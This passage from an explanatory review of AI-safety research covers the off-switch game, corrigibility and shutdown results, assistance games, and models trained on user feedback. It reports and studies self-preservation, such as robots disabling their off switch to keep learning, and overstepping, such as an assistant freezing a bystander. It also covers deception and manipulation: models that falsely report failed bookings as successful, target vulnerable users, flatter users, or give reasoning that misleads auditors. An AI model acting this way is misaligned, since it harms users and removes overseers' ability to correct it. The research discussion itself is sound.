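Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice one time in four. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 6 = 0.9, which is less than before but still more than the 0.4 for acting at once. The robot would do better by ignoring her only if she were wrong more than 43% of the time.

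The robot can also learn. If it watches her for months and never sees her open the box, it may become 98% sure that the papers are rubbish.

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect owner | Waiting for an owner who errs one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.98 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |

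Once the probability passes 0.9, the robot no longer defers to the owner who makes mistakes. At 0.98, her correct vetoes would prevent an average loss of only 0.09, while her needless vetoes would cause an average loss of 0.49. A robot that is certain of U has a reason to ignore any owner who might choose wrongly.

It is not always bad for an agent to prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Because the car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not, it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

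An error rate of one in four is crude, because it stays the same however much is at stake. The original analysis therefore assumes Boltzmann rationality, which for this choice gives

P(the owner allows the action) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−U/τ) )

Here τ is 1/β, so a larger τ means more mistakes. (The original paper uses the symbol β for what is called τ here.) With τ at 2, the owner wrongly keeps rubbish 27% of the time but lets the robot throw out needed papers only 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth 1.11 when the robot is 80% sure the papers are rubbish, but the robot still stops deferring once it is about 91% sure.

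Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is

Δ = σ² E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what her interventions would cost if they were random. The first is the benefit of her responding to how good the action really is, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. If μ is zero, the robot has no best guess to defend, so it waits for anyone who does even slightly better than chance.

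Later work relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's decision to five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns preferences from data. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If she is not, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch enabled, though uncertainty may not be enough.

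Making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies reduces the value it produces. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.98 but the designer has built the robot to believe 0.8, it would wait and get 1.44 instead of 1.84. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot for a population of customers with different preferences. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

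### When the robot has learned enough

Yudkowsky calls the loss of deference through learning the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot at 0.98 shows how this loss begins. It is still uncertain, but its owner's answer no longer provides enough information to make up for her mistakes. An agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward function can average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result, as if it had a fixed goal. A commenter in the forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also grants that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still something to learn.

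The robot may also expect to learn more, which can give it a reason to resist shutdown now. Suppose it is still 80% sure about the papers but has a fourth option. It can block its off switch, read the owner's letters until it knows whether she needs the papers, and then do the right thing. This is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while waiting for the owner who errs one time in four is worth 0.9. The robot would therefore block the switch even though it is still quite unsure what she wants. If the owner never made mistakes, the two options would be worth the same.

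In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They acknowledge that if there are other sources, the robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, records an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell points out that "keep observing" is an action the robot can propose. If the robot is certain that observing is harmless, he sees no problem, and if it is not certain, it should ask about that too. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it will act now to protect its later plans. Russell's reply works if the owner always chooses correctly, but a robot that expects her to make mistakes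 may have a reason not to ask her about observing either.

### Obedience and performance

If the robot's probabilities are right, its owner gains when it ignores her. At 0.98, she gets 1.84 on average instead of 1.44. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off in a game where a human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot does not know how much weight the human gives to different features of its actions, so it infers these weights from her orders. Its *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns for her compared with a robot that follows every order.

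Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot, which acts on its posterior mean, never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one. The best robot is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns the weights, it comes to follow the human's orders only when they are the best available, so its obedience falls to the rate at which she gives such orders. A human who makes many mistakes has the most to gain from a disobedient robot in the long run, but her orders are noisier evidence, so the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

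These results assume that the robot considers the right features. Suppose the owner can choose from three coffees. One is weak and cheap, one is strong and expensive, and the third is exactly halfway between them in strength and price. At least one of the first two is as good as the third, however someone weighs strength against price. If the owner orders the third because it is fair trade, a robot that knows only about strength and price will treat the order as a mistake and may bring her something else.

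In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered all ten features plus irrelevant ones obeyed more than robots that considered only the ten, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Developers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

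Milli and colleagues also looked for a way to detect missing features. They studied a robot that ignores any prior and uses the weights under which the human's orders are most probable. This robot follows her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one. Its behaviour doesn't change if it is wrong about how noisy her orders are.

In one experiment, the robot obeyed its first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it would often have refused, its list of features was probably incomplete, so it kept obeying from then on. This robot did better than an ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

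### When the robot's model is wrong

An owner can also lose out when her robot disobeys. Suppose the robot is 98% sure that a box contains rubbish, but 20% of such boxes contain papers she needs. Throwing them out earns her 0.4 on average, whereas waiting would earn her 0.9. The robot has no reason to notice its mistake, because it estimates that waiting would leave her 0.4 worse off.

The blog post gives a more extreme example. An AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about their favourite colour. It has some reason to cooperate while it needs to learn the colour. Once they tell it that the colour is red, it has no reason to cooperate, even though it is still wrong about whether they want the paperclips.

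Russell objects that this could happen only if the AI's prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. If the prior includes the true values, he argues, evidence should gradually raise their probability. And if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that differed by only 0.1%, an AI that maximised the latter would still achieve at least 99.9% of what people want, which is probably much more than they could achieve without help.

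A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) argues more generally that human mistakes are mostly harmless if the AI knows exactly what kind of mistakes people make. On this view, deference fails after full updating because the AI has the wrong prior over values, or the wrong model of how values produce behaviour. Fully updated deference would then be a form of misspecification rather than a separate problem.

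This diagnosis seems right, but it does not make the argument from uncertainty work, because people wanted deference largely as protection against such errors. If developers could write a prior that would reliably lead an AI to people's true values, they could let the AI act on what it learned and would have much less need for an off switch. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to write such a prior, and that any rule people can now write down would end up far from human values after all the updating.

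Theoretical results on goal inference support part of his worry. The observer who became almost certain that a chess player wanted to lose had updated correctly, but on a wrong model of human mistakes. Full updating may be a long way off, though. A system that still has a lot to learn from people could defer to them in the meantime, and researchers could use that time to improve its model. This would not help if the system became confident too early or resisted to protect its later plans.

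*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In its example game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In one game in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate 54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of games, so the average would be −0.6 even if every other game earned the maximum of 2.

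Letting the human order a shutdown does not help. The faulty robot is uncertain about her preferences and learns from her orders, but nothing it could learn would make shutting down seem better than continuing. Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which she is able to give that order, it will do so. Carey considers two ways of changing the robot's rewards to prevent this:

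- **A large reward for shutting down.** Robots without the error also shut down, so the average value falls to 0.
- **A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something. It fails if the robot can gain even a trivial amount, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, and preferably a small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

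Carey also describes an error that the test for missing features would not detect. Suppose the robot's model does not distinguish shutting down from some harmful action. The robot will still predict the human's orders perfectly and pass the test, but when it should shut down, it may take the harmful action instead.

### Shutting down when it should and shutting down when told

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes shutdown alignment from shutdown instructability. A system is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, given what she knows. It is *shutdown instructable* if it shuts down whenever she asks, ensures she will ask whenever continuing would be worse, and never gets into a position where shutting it down would do more harm than good. Without the last requirement, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

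A system can be shutdown aligned without ever obeying. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It shuts down exactly when it should, but if the user came to care only about whether it obeyed, it would work against them every time. Shutdown alignment therefore does not guarantee that a system will still do at least as well as shutting down if the user's values change. Carey and Everitt proved that this guarantee does hold for a system that obeys and keeps the human alert, as long as the change in values does not make her less alert.

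Assistance games aim at shutdown alignment, since the AI tries to do what is best for the human whether or not she asks. Carey and Everitt proved that an optimal AI in such a game is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

- The AI can work out the human's values from what it has observed.
- Its decision determines whether it shuts down.
- The human never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better.
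- The AI knows everything the human has observed, apart from her values.

Even then, the AI may not always obey. A shutdown-aligned system is guaranteed to obey an alert human's requests if three further conditions hold. The system must not shut down indiscriminately, stopping it must be safe, and whenever she asks it to shut down, it must consider it possible that she is right. An AI that already knows her values and everything she has seen can meet this last condition only if she never asks without good reason, like the perfect owner of the household robot.

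Carey and Everitt note that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances. They propose an algorithm that makes shutdown instructability a constraint on the system's behaviour, but the system would then need to know when the human is alert enough and when stopping is harmless. Both depend on the human's values, which the developers were already unsure about.

### An assistant that knows something its user doesn't

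In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human and an AI that shares her payoff.

In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

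| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, where new code would crash her computer. The average payoff is then 1. They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The user's answers stay the same, but the average payoff rises to 1.75. Running old code gains 3 on one version and loses only 1 on the other, so on average it is better for the assistant to run it without giving her a chance to stop it.

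The assistant could avoid this by telling the user which code it has. She could then choose correctly every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user already knows everything the assistant has observed, or if the assistant can tell her all of it.

Smaller improvements in the user's information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, but asks about only one of the two kinds of code when she knows the full number. In other cases, letting the assistant send slightly more detailed messages has the same effect.

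The user is better off in all these cases by the measure the assistant maximises. But Garber and colleagues point out that this measure may not capture everything she wants. She may also be unable to tell whether an assistant is bypassing her because it knows more or because its model is wrong.

### Many rounds, costly questions and rivals

So far, each decision about the off switch has come up only once, and asking the human has had no downside. Freedman and Gleave changed both assumptions. In one of their examples, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one harmful and one useful. It proposes the harmful action first, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that the action is harmful, but it stays on because it can propose the useful action in the next round.

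Giving the human another answer, "wait", solves this problem. She can use it to reject a single proposal, so an order to shut off means that neither action is worth taking. However, plans that cover many rounds are harder to judge, so she will probably make more mistakes with them, which gives the robot more reason to ignore her.

Asking also takes up the human's time. For a robot that is 98% sure about the box of papers, even an answer from a perfect owner is worth only 0.12. If interrupting her does more harm than that, the robot should go ahead without asking. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug or touching a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. A robot that asks less often may still shut off when someone tells it to.

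They also found that their disobedient robots were usually cautious. Most paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had just rejected. They suggest treating deference as a matter of degree. But this caution depends on the robot having a reasonable model of what the human wants. Carey's robot with the sign error carried out the rejected plan, resulting in a loss of 50.

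In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether an agent still defers to humans when it interacts with other agents. A system that would wait for approval when alone may have a reason to act at once if a rival could gain an advantage while it waits. If two systems each expect the other to act at once, both may act without asking.

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

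Some newer proposals aim to make an AI accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five separate utility functions and ranks them. Deference, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding large side effects all rank above the task, so no gain on the task can justify resisting shutdown. Nayebi proves guarantees for a version of Garber and colleagues' game and for games with several steps.

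In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI learns when to act and when to ask, while a human learns when to trust it and when to check. The AI does not try to infer the human's reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between a shorter and a longer run, and so has no reason to delay its shutdown. This agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective either.

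Developers would still have to build a system that has the intended ranking or preferences, and the sign error shows how much can depend on one line of code. They would also give up some performance. A household robot that ranks deference above a tidy hall would wait even when it is 98% sure that the owner doesn't need the papers. It would then earn 1.44 on average instead of 1.84, a loss of 0.4 whenever its model is right. If its model is so wrong that the owner always needs the papers, waiting prevents an average loss of 4.5, because she stops the robot three times out of four. Deference is therefore better on average if the model is this wrong more than about 8% of the time. With a possible loss of 600 instead of 6, that threshold would be below 0.1%. Developers have to estimate the probability of such an error themselves, because the robot's 98% already assumes that its model is right.

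## Assistants that learn what their users want

The household robot and its box of papers are a thought experiment, but researchers have built real assistants that infer what a person wants and help them achieve it. Their experiments mostly measured helpfulness, such as how much work an assistant saves or how highly people rate it. Few tested for safety, though a helpful assistant can still deceive its user, get in other people's way or refuse to stop.

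### Building a house from an unseen blueprint

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a set of possible goals, a discount factor γ and a probability distribution that generates the starting state and the goal θ. The human H and the assistant R both act at every step, but the assistant's policy can depend only on the history h of states and actions so far, not on θ. Together they try to maximise their shared reward:

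J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

Laidlaw and colleagues used more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier experiments mostly used about ten or fewer. In their game, a human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each action that brings the house closer to the blueprint and lose 1 point for each action that takes it further away.

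PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this. An untrained assistant's blocks are mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, and separates prediction from planning. A neural network reads the history and estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A search program then tries out possible sequences of actions and scores them by their expected reward:

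R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × p(θ | h)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 that a spot should hold a stone block. Placing one there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the probability were 0.4, placing the block would lose 0.2 points on average, and the assistant would do better to wait and watch. The table shows the results with a simulated human who imitates recordings of real players.

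| Assistant | Human's actions | House completed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

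The assistants' performance depended heavily on which simulated human they trained with. Some simulated humans planned almost perfectly and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these ideal planners performed worst when paired with other simulated humans. The best training partner combined imitation of real players with planning, and finished 44% in five minutes. A wrong model of human behaviour can therefore make an assistant less effective, just as it can mislead an observer.

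Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant on 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house alone and with three assistants, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, an experienced human player's at 4.0, and that of a model that had learned to imitate a human helper at 1.7. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break others like them.

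The study did not include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's ratings and then train the assistant to score well on it. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that people would find it hard to rate single actions in this game, such as moving left rather than up.

All of these results concern helpfulness. The assistant could do little harm beyond misplacing blocks, and nobody tested whether it would obey an order to stop. Within the game, the participants wanted only to build the house in the blueprint, so the assistant never had to work out why anyone would want that house.

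Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games avoid a safety problem with RLHF, which is that an assistant can gain by fooling the people who rate it. An assistance game instead rewards progress towards the goal itself. This works in Minecraft because the programmers can compare the house with its blueprint. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting written descriptions of tasks, then using one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user, but it might still gain by fooling the judge, and it would learn to expect only the kinds of task in the collection.

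### Users who act so as to be understood

A person who knows that an assistant is watching can choose actions that make their goal clearer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this helps only if the assistant expects them to do it.

In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and have already stacked two. The short shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. Suppose the robot starts 80% sure that the person wants the tall shape.

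A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants the short shape must place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place either block first, so they place one at the side half the time. If b is the robot's initial probability for the short shape, a block at the side raises it to

2b / (1 + b)

Here b is 0.2, so the probability rises to only one third. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. Assuming the person is more rational would not help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

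A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would react. The literal robot sometimes makes mistakes, but it is least likely to make one after a block on top, because that block leaves no doubt about the goal. If the robot's β is 1 and each correct block scores 1 point and each wrong one −1, a person who wants the tall shape expects 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. A person who wants the short shape expects −0.24 from starting on top and 0.68 from starting at the side. Starting at the side is therefore the better choice only for someone who wants the short shape.

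| The person's block | What the literal robot builds | What the pragmatic robot builds |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | Tall shape | Short shape |
| On top | Tall shape | Tall shape |

With the literal robot, nothing the person does can produce the short shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning the user can't steer it to every goal. Their pragmatic robot is corrigible in that sense, but they did not study whether it would accept shutdown. They proved that the pragmatic strategy is optimal for perfectly rational players if every goal has its own signal and no signal carries a penalty for the person. The robot can then compute the strategy quickly, although assistance games are usually very hard to solve.

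They had no human participants, and the example shows why these would matter. Suppose that real users act as if they were alone, and that 80% of them want the tall shape, as the robot assumes. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong for 20% of users. The pragmatic robot is wrong for the half of tall-shape users who start at the side, or 40% of all users. Even if users do signal, the robot can infer much from it only if it assumes they signal carefully. A block at the side raises the probability of the short shape from 20% to only 31% if the person's β is 1, but to 71% if it is 5.

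Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about pragmatic robots for this reason. They reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. This argument is good if users can learn the convention after a few mistakes, but weaker if the first mistake is serious.

### Helping without inferring a goal

Someone who clears boxes out of a corridor helps whoever walks down it next, wherever they are going. Myers, Ellis and colleagues apply this idea in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly the person's actions influence what happens later:

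I(A; S⁺ | s) = E[ log₂ ( P(S⁺ | s, A) / P(S⁺ | s) ) ]

Here A is the person's action, s the current state and S⁺ a later state. For example, suppose a person in a hall with four doors is equally likely to try any of them. If all four open, her choice determines which of four rooms she ends up in, and her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the doors, she stays in the hall half the time and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant that moves the boxes brings it back to 2 bits without knowing where she wants to go.

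Myers and colleagues proved that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for a Boltzmann-rational person's average reward. The average is over possible goals, which the proof assumes are spread evenly over all the states of the world, so the result may not hold for a particular person's goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

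They tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated human cook. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Increases empowerment | Infers the reward | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred a reward was hardly better than a random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Because it was a weak competitor, the results are only weak evidence of how a good method of goal inference would have done.

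Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant that suggests text as a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but then write the wrong function, which the programmer has to repair. The researchers trained theirs to write only predictable text. They cut finished programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real decision.

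In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version of the same model that was limited to short suggestions. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. People accepted 8.1% of them, up from 6.2% for the untrained version, and deleted less of what they had accepted. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and the study did not include an assistant that infers goals. The method also relies to some extent on a model of people, because it has to predict what a programmer will type next, but it avoids guessing what the program is for.

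An assistant that serves one person well can make life harder for others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 25-square grid with walls and boxes. One kind of assistant increased the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and acted on it. Neither was rewarded for helping or harming the bystander. The table shows how often, across 100 random layouts per row, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than alongside an assistant that acted at random.

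| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the last row, the assistant that inferred the goal froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moves at random when it estimated the user's future, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

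Increasing the user's empowerment could also harm a bystander. In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. This helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had harmed them, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. It also requires someone to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

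### Training on users' approval

OpenAI describes training a chatbot by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers then typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in the chatbot. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at the time, which may be poor evidence of what they ultimately want.

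Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

| Conversation | What the simulated users tended to reward | What the model learned to do |
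|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip when the booking system fails | Not hearing about the error | Say that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the dangers |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

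In the table, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in this way, which is unrealistic for personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore ran another version in which only 2% of users did so and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from the text it was given about them, and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this increases approval. Suppose most users approve of 90% of honest answers and 10% of harmful ones, while the vulnerable 2% approve of 10% of honest answers and 90% of harmful ones. A model that is honest with everyone gets approval 88.4% of the time, and one that gives everyone harmful answers gets it 11.6% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the answers it prefers gets approval 90% of the time. Harmful answers therefore increase approval only if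 the model has some information about the user, and the gain of 1.6 percentage points is so small that a company looking at average approval would hardly notice it.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Harmful models often scored the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, and some of those trained with safety data scored better.

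One trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and this reasoning usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An auditor who took it at face value would conclude that the model's goal was to help.

The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad answers in situations where they expected trouble. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right.

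**The GPT-4o update.** Something similar happened on a large scale on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

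*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI knew this but released the model anyway because users in trials had reacted well. Those trials measured users' approval, so they were unlikely to reveal that a model was too good at getting it.

OpenAI's explanation fits the experiments of Williams and colleagues, though training the same model with and without the new signal would be a more direct test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also notes that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Adapting the model to each user would address that, but it would also give the model the kind of information that let the simulated chatbot pick out vulnerable people.

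Because ratings can reward flattery, an alternative is to learn from experts' examples of good answers. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward from such examples by training a simple classifier to distinguish them from the model's own answers. The classifier uses eight features of each answer, including its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer came from an expert.

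The experiment trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Fine-tuning directly on the examples produced a win rate of 79.0%, excluding ties, and further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. On a second model, the method raised the win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly raised it to 75.9%.

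The learned reward was also easy to exploit. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped updating the classifier, the first model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, because the classifier had learned that experts write longer answers. By the end, the classifier rated the expert's answer above the model's in only about 8% of comparisons, and the win rate had fallen to 58.1%. Updating the classifier as the model changed kept the answers at about 650 tokens. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Atari games eight years earlier.

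Despite the paper's title, another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the example answers. The experiment therefore tests whether a small model can learn from a larger one's answers and does not show that the method would recover people's values from their own writing.

### Rules that put human control first

A developer can also write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Nayebi's ranked utility functions also put deference first, but they are written in mathematics instead of ordinary language.

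Such a rule is attractive because it applies whatever the user wants. A model that follows Microsoft's rule would accept shutdown even if it were certain of its user's goals, unlike the robot in the off-switch game. People can also read a written rule, argue about it and test whether a model follows it, which they can't do with preferences encoded in a reward model.

But a rule affects behaviour only through training. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft provides no evidence of how well such rules work. OpenAI already had written principles when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it teaches its models to apply these principles partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Williams and colleagues also tried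 giving their filtering model a written list of principles, but this filter did not clearly outperform the others.

A rule requiring an assistant to accept shutdown doesn't specify which house to build or which flight to book, so the assistant still has to work out what the user wants. The draft's rule would require the booking assistant to admit that the booking had failed. If its developers also trained it on users' ratings, users would give it a thumbs-down for admitting this.

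## Whether an accurate model of others' values can itself be a danger

The robot in the off-switch game uses what it learns about its owner's values to help the owner only because its designers gave it that objective. A con artist may know exactly what his victim hopes for, and that knowledge makes him more dangerous.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that an AI given a slightly wrong objective would not correct it after becoming intelligent enough to understand what its programmers meant. This view is often shortened to "the genie knows but doesn't care". On this view, the programmers can't solve the problem by telling the AI to adopt their real values once it understands them, because they would have to write that instruction down too, and the AI would follow whatever they had actually written.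 Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes MIRI's comparison with evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent.

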